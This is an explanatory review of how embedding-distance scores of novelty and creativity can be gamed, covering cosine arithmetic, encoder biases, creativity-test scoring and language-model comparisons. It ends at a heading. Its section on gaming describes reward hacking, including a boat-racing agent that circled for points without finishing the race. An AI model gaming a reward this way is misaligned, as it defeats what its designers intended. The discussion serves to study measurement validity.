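# How gameable are embedding-distance measures of novelty and creativity in AI systems

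## What embedding distance measures and what it means to game it

An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that a trained model assigns to a word, text, image or program so that similar items get similar vectors. Researchers use the distance between embeddings to measure novelty. A text counts as novel if its vector lies far from the vector of its prompt, or from the vectors of everything written earlier. They also call a batch of answers diverse when the vectors lie far apart. No human judge has to read the texts, so the method scales to millions of documents. Psychologists use it to score creativity tests, and computer scientists use it to compare language models. Some engineers also include the distance in the reward used to train a system. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that writes short hints for another model.

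All of these uses assume that distance between vectors correlates with the kind of difference people care about. Gaming means raising the score without raising the novelty or creativity it is meant to measure, whether or not anyone intends to. How easy that is depends a good deal on where the vectors come from.

### How a text becomes a vector

Word embeddings rest on an old observation in linguistics that words occurring in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. "Tea" and "coffee", for example, both turn up near "cup", "hot" and "drink". Stanford researchers made GloVe, a set of word vectors released in 2014, with a program that counts how often each pair of words occurs close together in billions of words of text. The program then adjusts the vectors, often 300 numbers per word, to fit those counts as closely as possible, without using any definitions. Opposites can also have vectors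 that are close together, because people write about hot soup and cold soup in much the same sentences.

Whole sentences need a different tool, a sentence encoder. It usually starts out as a language model, which produces one vector for each word or word fragment; the encoder averages these, or keeps only the last one. Engineers then train it on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a sentence and its paraphrase. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, used a standard form of the training objective. For an anchor text A with partner P,

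loss = −log [ exp(s(A, P)/τ) / Σ exp(s(A, D)/τ) ]

Here s is cosine similarity (worked out below), the sum runs over P and every other candidate text D in the same batch, and τ is a constant, 0.05 in this case. Lowering the loss turns A's vector toward P's and away from the others. Because τ is small, small differences in similarity have a large effect. If P's cosine similarity to A is 0.1 higher than another candidate's, P's term in the sum is e², or about 7.4, times as large. After training, the encoder places texts close together if they are related in the way the training pairs were. An encoder trained mostly on questions paired with their answers will put a question near its answer, even though the two hardly state the same thing.

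### A cosine distance by hand

*S-DAT* (2025), a paper on scoring creativity tests in several languages, gives the usual formulas. For two vectors a and b,

cosine similarity = a·b / (|a| |b|), and cosine distance = 1 − cosine similarity.

The dot product a·b is the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite directions), so distance runs from 0 to 2.

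Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose tea = (2, 1, 2), coffee = (1, 2, 2) and treaty = (2, −2, 1). Each vector has length 3, because the squares of its numbers add up to 9. Tea and coffee have a dot product of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9 and their distance is about 0.11. Tea and treaty have a dot product of 4 − 2 + 2 = 4, so their distance is about 0.56. Coffee and treaty have a dot product of 0, so their distance is 1. Researchers call these distances semantic when they interpret them as differences in meaning.

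### Three scores

Different reference points produce quite different distance scores. Let d(y, z) be the cosine distance between the embeddings of y and z.

The simplest score for an answer y is its distance to the prompt p:

prompt distance = d(p, y)

Another takes a collection R of earlier items (past outputs, published papers, a model's usual answers) and finds the distance to the nearest one:

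nearest-item distance = min over r in R of d(y, r)

*One Model, Many Modes* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) defines novelty as an answer's distance to the nearest answer from an unmodified model. Albalak and colleagues instead use the average distance to their reference answers. If an answer copies one of 100 reference answers word for word and lies at distance 0.8 from the other 99, its nearest-item distance is 0, but its average distance is 0.79.

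For a set of k answers y₁ to y_k, the usual score is the mean over all pairs:

mean pairwise distance = (2 / (k(k−1))) · Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ), summed over i < j

*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) collects 21 ways of scoring diversity from embeddings and finds that this one is the most widely used.

### What the pairwise mean depends on

Mean pairwise distance reduces to something much simpler. Scale every vector to length 1, which changes no cosine, and call the results x₁ to x_k and their mean m. Their sum is then km. Squaring the length of that sum gives

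k²|m|² = k + Σ xᵢ·xⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j

because each vector's product with itself is 1. There are k(k−1) such ordered pairs, so the average cosine is (k|m|² − 1)/(k − 1). Subtracting this from 1 leaves

mean pairwise distance = (k/(k−1)) · (1 − |m|²).

The three words above can be used to check this identity. Their mean vector is (5, 1, 5)/9, which has a squared length of 51/81, so the identity gives a mean distance of 1.5 × (1 − 51/81) = 0.556. Averaging the three distances, 0.11, 0.56 and 1, gives the same figure. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) state the identity in terms of similarity, with the mean cosine of a large set very nearly equal to the squared length of its mean vector.

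So for a fixed number of answers, the score depends only on the length of the mean vector. Suppose five of ten answers are copies of one sentence and the other five are copies of another, and the two sentences' embeddings are at right angles. Of the 45 pairs, 25 are at distance 1 and 20 at distance 0, so the score is 0.56. Ten different answers, with every pair at distance 0.56, get the same score, though a reader would call the first set repetitive and the second varied. (Determinant-based scores, covered later with language-model training, drop to zero if any two answers coincide.) Optimisation makes the problem worse. *Comparative Analysis of Indicators for Multiobjective Diversity Optimization* (2024) points out that maximising the sum of pairwise distances produces clusters of points instead of an even spread.

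The identity also shows that the number of topics has little effect on the score once there are several. If a large set divides evenly among g topics at right angles to one another, and answers within a topic are identical, then |m|² = 1/g and the score is close to 1 − 1/g. Ten topics give 0.90 and fifty give 0.98. This probably helps explain a result from Su and colleagues, who built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences with known diversity and tested whether each measure ranked them correctly. The sets varied in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences fell among them, and how unrelated the topics were. Mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but on real sentences its average correlation with the true order fell to about half, and several other measures did better on all three aspects. Su and colleagues advise against using it.

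### The half of creativity that distance leaves out

The standard definition of creativity requires both originality and effectiveness (Runco and Jaeger, 2012). Psychologists also describe effectiveness as being "useful", "worthwhile", "fit" or "appropriate to the task at hand", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Some researchers keep usefulness but want a further condition. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argued for a definition modeled on patent law, which requires an invention to be new, useful and non-obvious.

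Novelty also depends on what an item is compared with. Albalak and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in all of human history. An embedding score measures only how far an item is from the reference set chosen by the score's designers, which usually covers a tiny part of that history.

Suppose the prompt asks how a town library could attract more visitors. "Open later in the evening" is sensible but stale. "Lend out sewing machines and ladders" is less expected and would plausibly work. "Ethanol boils at 78 degrees" is further from the question than either, but it is useless, and distance to the prompt does not measure usefulness.

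Useless answers are also far more numerous than good ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of twenty words, and nearly all of them are gibberish that has nothing to do with libraries. Only a tiny fraction of the strings that are far from the prompt are also good. A search that optimizes only for distance will therefore end up with useless strings unless its starting point prevents this. Language models have such a starting point because they mostly write fluent, relevant text before anyone changes their reward. How long that protection lasts is an empirical question.

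Experiments with people also show that remote responses are not necessarily creative. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Heinen and Johnson in which participants gave a verb in response to a noun. Random verbs scored highest on novelty and lowest on appropriateness, common verbs did the opposite, and creative answers fell in between. If this holds generally, more distance is better only up to a point. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) tested a different novelty score, based on how rare word sequences are in corpora of trillions of words. About 91% of the highly novel expressions were not judged creative by human raters. This result does not transfer directly to embeddings, but neither score measures whether the text makes sense in context.

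### Gaming the score

Goodhart's law describes the general problem. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later said more plainly that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem reward hacking when a system learns to collect reward without doing the task its designers intended. In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and never finished the race. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the reward and the goal differ in some case and the search reaches that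 case.

A distance score can be gameable in several senses, and the same score can do well on one test and badly on another.

A researcher can test an embedding-distance score on a process with no creativity, such as drawing words at random from a dictionary. If the random process scores highest, the score alone cannot separate originality from noise. This happened with the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten nouns as different from each other as possible. Random nouns outscored every family of language models that Nakajima and colleagues tested. The score may still track something real among people who answer sincerely, since they don't normally pick words at random.

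Test-takers may answer less sincerely once they know how they are scored. One way to test this is to explain the scoring rule to them and see whether their scores rise. A rise alone proves little, because people who learn that originality counts may simply try harder to be original, so the answers also need to be rated separately. If the distances grow but the ratings don't change, coaching can raise the score without improving the answers.

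Training a system on the score tests the score most severely, because training tries thousands of variants and strengthens whatever raised the number, including tricks that no person would think of or bother with. This risk arises only when distance feeds back into learning. *The Value of Not Knowing* (D'Ambrosio, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) did not carry it. The study removed a topic such as vaccination from a language model's training data, asked the model for ideas on that topic, and reported that the ideas lay further out in embedding space than those of ordinary models. The models had not been trained to increase this distance, so reward hacking is not a concern. Distance alone cannot show whether ignorance produced originality or just noise. That also requires ratings of usefulness, which the study collected.

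### Faults in the ruler itself

Cosine distance measures difference in meaning less consistently than we have assumed so far, and each of its errors is also a way to raise a score without a new idea.

Many encoders crowd their vectors into a narrow cone, so that any two texts look alike. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured this on nineteen encoders. The worst was GPT-2, a 2019 language model not trained on sentence pairs. Random pairs of sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996, and one of the 768 coordinates held 41% of the variance. By the identity above, a cone means a long mean vector and little room for the score to vary. Training on pairs usually spreads the vectors out, but E5-Mistral had such training and stayed crowded. Cosine is a sound formula when the encoder is well spread. On the ten well-spread encoders, none of eighteen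 alternative formulas beat cosine at matching human similarity labels by more than a trivial margin. On the nine crowded ones, the best alternative gained 0.055 in rank correlation on average. Removing the ten strongest directions from the crowded encoders eliminated 87% of that advantage, while removing ten random directions eliminated 10%.

The cone also means that raw distances can't be compared between encoders. In Liu and Shu's data, random pairs of Reddit comments were on average 0.08 apart under DeBERTa (a language model without sentence-pair training), 0.48 under the sentence encoder BGE and 0.89 under mpnet, another sentence encoder. A distance of 0.5 is therefore far above average under DeBERTa, about average under BGE and well below average under mpnet.

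Text length also affects the score. Liu and Shu cut each of 20,000 comments to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words and measured again. Going from 150 words to 10 tripled the mean pairwise distance under DeBERTa, from 0.032 to 0.096, and raised it from 0.39 to 0.55 under BGE, but barely changed it under mpnet. The effect was large enough to have produced a false finding in an earlier study by Liu, which had concluded that comments by conservatives on one political forum grew more alike after the release of ChatGPT, relative to comments by liberals on another. Swapping every comment for a random one of about the same length reproduced 81% of that difference. A system rewarded for diversity under an encoder with this bias could earn much of its reward by writing less. But a designer cannot tell in advance whether longer or shorter texts will score higher, because on Stack Exchange answers,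 distance under mpnet rose as texts grew toward 40 words.

Embedding distance can reflect wording more than content. Adeola made triples from more than 83,000 short texts, each containing the original, a wordy rewrite that kept every fact, and a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. An 80-million-parameter encoder placed the near-copy closer to the original in 99.58% of test cases. The average distance was 0.008 for the near-copy and 0.173 for the rewrite, so by this measure restating a text at length was about twenty times as novel as changing one of its facts. The rewrites were about five times as long, which explains part of the gap, but the near-copy was also closer by a wide margin even when the rewrite was among the least lengthened. Training on the triples helped, but the rewrite was still closer in only 29% of cases. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning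 for Subjective Questions* (2025) abandoned a plan to use mean pairwise embedding scores to measure how far a model's simulated opinions differed, because the scores followed vocabulary more than opinion.

However, subject matter usually affects embedding distance more than style does. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compared 73 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus-ride anecdote, each in a different style, with 73 news items about varied events that Félix Fénéon wrote in one style. The news items were more spread out than the retellings under nine of twelve encoders in French and eleven of twelve in English. The effect of style was less consistent. Rewriting Queneau's versions in one style should have drawn them together, but in English six encoders moved them significantly further apart. The team measured spread after reducing the vectors to two dimensions,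 which may explain some of the inconsistency.

Word frequency can distort the embedding distance between single words. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) warned that words of similar frequency are placed closer together than their meanings warrant. Nakajima and colleagues note that GloVe can inflate the novelty of lists with uncommon nouns, because its training data contain too few examples to place those nouns accurately. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosine understated the similarity of frequent words, relative to human judgements, when used with BERT, a language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. Obscure vocabulary may therefore raise novelty scores under one model but not another.

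The choice of embedding model matters moderately for lists of nouns and more for sentences. *Probing the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) found that DAT scores from GloVe correlated at 0.82 and 0.91 with scores from two other sets of word vectors. For sentences, Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance under one encoder was weak at detecting both the number of topics and how even their shares were. It was reasonable at both under another encoder, and good only at detecting evenness under a third. A result found with only one encoder may therefore be specific to it.

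Embedding distance still has some value despite these problems. Liu and Shu reanalysed a randomised experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which writers who saw an AI-generated story idea produced stories more alike than those of writers without help. The effect held under all three of their encoders, including DeBERTa, but a common correction, subtracting the average vector and rescaling the remainder to length 1, reversed it. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports that a plain sentence-embedding score separated varied sets of answers from repetitive ones better than the paper's own new measure, which trailed by 3.7% to 21%. Those sets had human-grounded diversity labels, and none of the answers had been written to get a high embedding score.

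## Scoring human answers to the Alternate Uses Task

Psychologists turned to semantic distance because rating creativity by hand is slow and raters often disagree. They have applied it most to the Alternate Uses Task, a test of divergent thinking (producing many varied answers to an open question) that goes back to J. P. Guilford. A participant sees the name of a common object, such as a brick, and usually has two or three minutes to list creative uses for it. Researchers measure fluency, the number of answers, and judge how original each answer is.

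Originality is normally judged by a small group of raters, often undergraduates, who mark every answer from 1 to 5 for how uncommon, remote from ordinary uses and clever it is. A study can produce thousands of answers, and raters become less reliable as they tire. *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis* (Beaty and Johnson, 2020) reanalysed a study in which four raters had marked 171 people's uses for a box. Correlations between pairs of raters, based on the average mark each rater gave each person, ranged from 0.54 to 0.74.

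Semantic distance is a much cheaper substitute. It is based on the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick's 1962 argument that creative thinking connects remotely associated ideas. If he was right, a use whose words rarely appear in the same contexts as "brick" should tend to be more creative than one whose words often do.

Suppose three people each give one answer when asked for uses of a brick. "Build a wall" is dull, and it gets a low score because "wall" and "brick" often appear together. "Crush it to make red stage make-up" is clever because it relies on a property of bricks that most people ignore, and it should score well because "make-up" rarely appears near "brick". "Saxophone Thursday" isn't a use, but it would probably score at least as high because its words are just as unrelated to bricks. Clever answers can also score low. "Drill holes in it as a nest for wild bees" would work, but people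 often use "drill" and "holes" when writing about bricks.

Beaty and Johnson acknowledge that participants could "hack" the score by answering with random words. They advise researchers to screen the answers first, a step they say human rating doesn't need.

### How closely SemDis matched the raters

Beaty and Johnson built a website, SemDis, to calculate these distances. It uses five semantic spaces, or sets of word vectors. One is GloVe, another comes from word counts in school textbooks and literature, and the other three come from small neural networks trained to predict a word from its neighbours in web pages, film subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Which words count as remote depends partly on the text used to build the space, so Beaty and Johnson used a statistical model to extract what the five sets of scores had in common. They did the same for the raters' marks and estimated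 the correlation between the two common factors.

For uses of a box and a rope, the correlation was 0.91 among the 171 people and 0.75 in another sample of 142. It was 0.45 for uses of a brick, in a sample of 133 people who had ten minutes to answer. In a different task, 58 people gave four creative associations to each of eight nouns, and the correlation was 0.85. Beaty and Johnson note that their raters were told to prioritize novelty and remoteness, which probably raised the correlations.

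Extracting common factors also removes much of the random error, so these correlations are higher than those between one distance score and one rater. In the brick study, correlations between a single space and a single rater ranged from 0.15 to 0.48, while the raters correlated with each other at 0.71 to 0.78. In *A mad method to assess idea novelty*, Yu, Beaty and colleagues tried to fit the same kind of model to the box and rope answers but sometimes got impossible correlations, above 1, so they computed a separate score for each person instead. With those scores, the method behind the 0.91 correlated with the ratings at 0.61.

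### Turning several words into one score

The result also depends heavily on how the program combines the words of an answer. The simplest way is to add the vectors of "red", "stage" and "make-up" and measure how far the sum lies from "brick". When Beaty and Johnson did this for the 171 people, the correlation with human ratings was −0.37, meaning that people whose answers the raters found more creative tended to get lower distances.

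Answer length probably explains this. Suppose every vector has length 1, each word of an answer has cosine c with the prompt, and any two words of the answer have cosine ρ with each other. The sum of n such words has length √(n + n(n−1)ρ), and its cosine with the prompt is

nc / √(n + n(n−1)ρ).

With c = ρ = 0.1, a single word lies at distance 0.90 from the prompt, four words at 0.82 and eight at 0.78. None of the added words is any closer to the prompt than the original one. What the words share adds up, while their differences partly cancel. (Yu and colleagues treat addition as equivalent to averaging the words' separate distances, but in this example that average stays at 0.90.)

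Forthmann and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2019 with simulated and real answers. Psychologists call it elaboration bias, where elaboration means the amount of detail in an answer. In the SemDis data, longer answers got higher marks from people (r = 0.41) but lower distances when word vectors were added together (r = −0.25). Deleting stop words, such as "the" and "to", reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

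Beaty and Johnson got their 0.91 by multiplying the vectors coordinate by coordinate instead. Distance then rose with length (r = 0.47), as the human marks did. But multiplication can change a coordinate's sign. If two words have the vectors (0.5, −0.4, 0.3) and (−0.2, −0.5, 0.6), their product is (−0.10, 0.20, 0.18), and the second coordinate is positive even though it was negative for both words. Two words that resemble the prompt on that coordinate can therefore produce a vector that doesn't. Over hundreds of coordinates, such sign changes should leave most products nearly at a right angle to the prompt, whatever the words mean. The brick data fit this explanation, with an average distance between 0.94 and 0.99 depending on the space.

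Yu and colleagues' results suggest that multiplication mostly separated one-word answers from longer ones. They pooled 7,097 answers to the box, rope and brick prompts. After stop words were removed, 47% of the answers had only one word, and these got low scores. Among the longer answers, scores fluctuated with length but showed no trend, and their correlation with human ratings was −0.04. Because raters also mark one-word answers lower, much of the earlier agreement may have come from length.

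Their own method, maximum associative distance (MAD), avoids combining vectors at all. The program measures the distance from the prompt to each word of the answer and keeps the largest. If the prompt is "box" and the answer is "breakdance platform", the score is the distance between "box" and "breakdance". MAD agreed with human ratings better than multiplication did in all three datasets:

| Prompt | People | Multiplication, as reported by Beaty and Johnson | Multiplication, recomputed by Yu and colleagues | MAD |
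|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box and rope | 171 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Box and rope | 142 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Brick | 133 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Part of the gain comes from a longer list of stop words, which raised the figure for multiplication from 0.61 to 0.68 in the first dataset. But MAD also still correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of individual answers longer than one word, while multiplication showed no correlation with them.

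Average MAD scores rise with answer length much as human ratings do, partly because an extra word can raise the maximum distance but never lower it. For example, the score for "Build a wall around a giraffe" is the distance between "giraffe" and the prompt. A participant who knew this could add an unrelated word to every answer to raise its score, so MAD's advantage holds only when people answer sincerely.

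Filler can distort scores unintentionally. In *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, Koivisto and Grassini (2023) used SemDis to compare chatbots with 256 people. They had to edit the answers to remove a confound, because the chatbots often used the expression "DIY", which appeared only twice in the human answers.

### Many ideas or good ones

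Most participants give several answers, which researchers must combine into one score per person. Adding up the distances favours people who write a lot. Ten dull answers with a distance of 0.6 each total 6, while three clever ones with a distance of 0.9 each total 2.7. Averaging fixes this, but it penalises someone who has one brilliant idea and then lists a few ordinary ones.

*Semantic Distance and the Alternate Uses Task* (Beaty, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) suggests scoring only a person's best answer. This doesn't completely remove the influence of quantity, because someone who gives more answers has more chances of a high score. *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments* (Saretzki, Andrae and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of combining a person's scores and found that newer alternatives to sums and averages reduced the influence of quantity.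 These newer methods needed at least three answers per person to be reasonably reliable. Scoring the top three ideas was among the methods that agreed best with other measures of creativity.

Counting only the best ideas makes sense when people rate them, because a rater would not choose a nonsensical one. It is riskier when ideas are scored by embedding distance, because one nonsensical answer, such as "saxophone Thursday", among ten sensible ones could determine the whole score, whereas an average would dilute its effect.

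The choice of object also affects reliability. Beaty and colleagues started with 46 objects and kept 13, including "brick", for which distance scores gave a reasonably reliable measure of the same underlying ability. They advise against compound prompts such as "guitar string".

### Remoteness without relevance

How well a distance score measures creativity depends on what participants are trying to do. In Heinen and Johnson's noun-and-verb experiment, participants told to be creative gave verbs that were more distant than common ones but less distant than random ones. They evidently avoided the most remote words, even though an instruction to be creative doesn't mention relevance.

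Beaty and Johnson later reanalysed only the answers that people gave under the creative instructions. In two samples, of 62 and 56 people, semantic distance correlated with rated novelty at 0.73 and 0.95, with rated creativity at 0.49 and 0.73, and with rated appropriateness at −0.81 and −0.93. People who gave more distant verbs therefore tended to give less appropriate ones. The correlations with novelty and appropriateness partly follow from the definitions, because the rating guide allowed a novel response to be "completely unrelated to the noun" and the raters judged appropriateness by how related the verb was. The lower correlation with creativity is more informative, because the definition of creativity combined novelty with appropriateness and added cleverness.

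Orwig, Luchini and colleagues (2025), in *A ‘sweet spot’ for creative ideation*, fitted curves instead of straight lines to 3,448 uses for objects from the Alternate Uses Task, 2,430 questions and 4,376 metaphors. In all three tasks, human creativity ratings rose with semantic distance until about 0.9 to 1 and then stopped rising. Ordinary answers can already be in that range, as the averages in the SemDis brick study were. The participants were answering in good faith, so the curve is weak evidence about a set full of nonsense, where one would expect it to fall.

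Some tests don't require answers to relate to an object. In forward flow, a participant starts from one word and keeps writing the next word that comes to mind. The score is the average distance between each word and the words before it, so "candle, church, election, shark" would score higher than "candle, wax, bee, honey." Gray and colleagues found in 2019 that people with higher forward flow did better on several creativity measures, including human ratings on the Alternate Uses Task, after controlling for general cognitive ability. This is evidence that distance tracks something about how people think. However, a random list of words would also score very high, just as random nouns score well on the DAT, which researchers have also validated in people.

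Beaty and Johnson defend semantic distance but accept most of these limits. They call it a measure of novelty and a proxy for creativity that leaves out usefulness and wit. They argue that undergraduate raters are also a proxy, and that raters get tired, have biases and disagree with each other. Heinen and Johnson's results also suggest that people who try to be creative mostly stay relevant without help. This defence is reasonable for research with volunteers who gain nothing from a high score, but much weaker for a school admissions test or any other setting where people have a reason to learn how the scoring works. Screening out nonsense would help there, but someone would have to read the answers, which semantic distance was meant to avoid.

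### From test scores to achievement

Researchers usually care about the Alternate Uses Task because they hope it reflects creativity outside the laboratory. Semantic distance can serve that purpose only if it agrees with human ratings of the answers and if performance on the task predicts creative achievement.

Divergent-thinking scores are weakly correlated with creative achievement. A 2008 meta-analysis by the psychologist Kyung Hee Kim put the correlation at about 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in achievement between people. The correlation she found for intelligence was slightly lower, at 0.17. Beaty and Johnson cite more favourable evidence, including individual studies with moderate to large correlations and a 50-year follow-up of schoolchildren who had taken Paul Torrance's creativity tests.

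Two positive correlations also don't guarantee a third. If distance correlates with ratings at 0.75, and ratings with achievement at 0.22, the correlation between distance and achievement could mathematically be anything from −0.48 to 0.81. If distance were related to achievement only through what the raters see, that correlation would be about 0.17 (0.75 × 0.22).

Studies comparing distance with measures of creativity outside the test have given mixed results. In the first box and rope sample, Beaty and Johnson found that distance correlated at 0.21 with questionnaires about creative hobbies and achievements, compared with 0.43 for human ratings. In the second sample the figures were 0.03 and 0.16, neither statistically significant. Human ratings also correlated more strongly with openness to experience, the personality trait most often associated with creativity, in all three samples (0.30,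 0.48 and 0.57, against 0.03, 0.24 and 0.19 for distance). MAD also fell short of human ratings. In the first sample, Yu and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.23 with a checklist of creative activities but had no reliable correlation with publicly recognised achievements. Distance seems to capture part of what raters respond to but miss some of what is relevant to creativity outside the test.

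### Scorers trained on human ratings

Many psychologists have since moved to language models trained to predict human ratings. Open Creativity Scoring, a website that offers both kinds of tool, now labels semantic distance "legacy" and recommends a trained scorer, Ocsai. *The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ocsai's developers trained GPT-3 on 27,217 human-rated answers from nine datasets. Ocsai's scores correlated with human ratings at up to 0.81, compared with 0.20 for semantic distance. SemDis's 0.91 is much higher than that 0.20 largely because it compares people rather than individual answers and is corrected for error.

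Unlike a distance formula, a trained scorer can in principle learn to give "saxophone Thursday" a 1 if its training data include enough such answers. General-purpose language models can also score answers. *Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* compared five language-model scorers on answers from 300 people. The general-purpose models' scores predicted outside measures as well as human ratings did, or slightly better, especially when only each person's top three ideas counted.

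Scorers trained on human ratings can also pick up the raters' habits, such as a preference for longer answers. *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German* describes a scoring formula from the late 1960s that already used simple statistics such as word counts to predict human marks. A learned preference for length becomes a problem when the answers come from a source that is wordier than the people in the training data.

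Domanti and colleagues tested this with 4,813 uses for a shoe and a fork, 1,265 of them from 81 Italian students and the rest from OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Human raters placed GPT-4o between the more creative half of the students and the less creative half. Three automated scorers (Ocsai, the similar CLAUS, and GPT-4o itself) placed it above both halves. Ocsai's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.59 on the students' answers alone but at 0.28 across the whole set.

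The team then cut every answer down to its core idea. For example, a response that described a shoe as a "portable Zen garden" and then listed the sand, pebbles and toothpick rake would be cut to those three words. The more creative students now scored higher than GPT-4o with all three scorers, although the difference was not statistically significant for Ocsai. The average score GPT-4o gave its own answers fell from 3.49 to 2.06 on a scale of 1 to 5. A good part of the original scores had therefore come from padding.

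The study has two weaknesses. The human raters never marked the shortened answers, so we don't know how much their scores would have dropped. The study also used each scorer's marks to pick out the more creative half of the students, which favors that half in a comparison with an unselected set of GPT-4o answers.

Urban, Kmoníčková and Urban found a smaller effect in *AI is Misled by GenAI*. They made answers from seven language models less wordy without changing the ideas, and scored both versions with Ocsai, CLAUS and two semantic-distance tools. The models' typical lead over 30 human participants shrank from 1.46 standard deviations to 0.80. By this estimate, style accounted for a little under half of the lead.

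*Assessing the robustness of automated scoring of divergent thinking tasks* came close to testing outright nonsense, which is a harsher test than padding or rewording. Hilker, Forthmann and Doebler used a scorer trained to predict human marks from GloVe vectors, and replaced words in 2,690 different answers about bricks and paperclips with synonyms from a database. For 42% of the answers, they found a replacement that changed the score by at least as much as the scorer's usual error. On average, the altered answers scored slightly higher.

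Some of the replacements made no sense as uses. In a second version of the experiment, Hilker and colleagues replaced "house" with "sign of the zodiac", a synonym only in astrology, and the predicted mark rose by 0.91 points. Changing "castle" to "rook" added 0.84. Training the scorer on 500 altered answers cut its typical error on those answers to 0.21 points, but its error on altered answers it had not seen was still 0.49. The result shows that training on human ratings does not by itself keep nonsense from scoring well. However, this scorer was a random forest, a much simpler program than the language model behind Ocsai, so we can't tell from it how often Ocsai would make the same mistake.

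## Language models and the ten-unrelated-words test

The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks people to name ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. In *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity* (2021), Olson, Nahas and colleagues gave it to 8,914 people. Most people finish in about a minute and a half, and a program scores the answers. Because each answer is a single word, the DAT avoids the problem of combining words that troubled distance scores on the Alternate Uses Task. Researchers soon used the test to compare language models with people.

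### Rules and scoring

Participants must write single-word nouns, with no proper nouns or technical terms. They have four minutes and must think of the words themselves instead of looking around the room. Very specific words can inflate the score, so the program accepts only lowercase words from a common dictionary. Looking around the room lowered scores in pilot tests, since the things on one desk tend to be related.

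The program keeps the first seven valid words, which leaves room for a few misspellings, and looks up their GloVe vectors. The score is the mean pairwise distance times 100:

DAT = (100/21) · Σ (1 − cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)), summed over the 21 pairs of the seven words

Olson and colleagues print three lists from participants. "Arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body" scored 50. "Bag, bee, burger, feast, office, shoes, tree" scored 78, which is about average. Most of its pairs are 70 to 90 apart, but bag and shoes are only 50 apart, and burger and feast are 61 apart. "Hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin" scored 95. The closest pairs in that list are 85 apart, and prickle and tickets are 114 apart, which means the angle between their vectors is somewhat larger than a right angle.

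The paper gives 200 as the theoretical maximum, but seven words can't reach it. By the identity in the first section, the mean pairwise distance of k vectors is at most k/(k − 1). The maximum score is therefore 200 for two words, when their vectors point in opposite directions, and 116.7 for seven. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2024), in *Divergent Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, put the practical limit for this vocabulary at about 110. That leaves little room above 100, the score of seven words whose vectors are at right angles to each other.

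### Does it measure creativity in people?

The test is based on the idea that naming unrelated words takes effort. Someone who has just written "cat" will tend to think of "dog". To come up with an unrelated word, they have to suppress "dog" or have a memory in which remote ideas come to mind easily. Psychologists have linked both abilities to creativity.

Olson and colleagues compared DAT scores with Alternate Uses Task scores for fluency, flexibility (the number of different kinds of use) and originality (giving uses that few other participants had listed).

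| Sample | People | Flexibility | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melbourne students, first group | 141 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| The same group after screening | 57 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Melbourne students, second group | 225 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| Online volunteers, one use per object | 355 | – | 0.13 | – |

The screening removed students who had misunderstood the instructions or reported using a strategy, such as naming objects around them. Correlations were higher after the screening, which suggests that strategies weaken the test, although with 57 people the margin of error is wide. The online volunteers gave one use for each of two objects, and the paper attributes their low correlation to this short version of the task.

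The other evidence is also positive but modest. Fifty people who took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (r = 0.73). DAT scores also correlated at 0.22 to 0.34 with the rated appropriateness of answers in a test that asks for a word related to two others, such as "neck" for "giraffe" and "scarf". These correlations were about as strong as those between the older tests. But DAT scores correlate most strongly with flexibility and with the rarity of a person's answers, neither of which directly measures whether an answer is good. Olson and colleagues accept that the test captures originality better than appropriateness, and that high scores may partly reflect loose thinking instead of creativity. In a press release carried by Medical Xpress, *People who are more creative can think of ideas with greater 'distances'* (2021), Olson called the task a measure of "only a sliver of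 one type of creativity".

### Giving the test to language models

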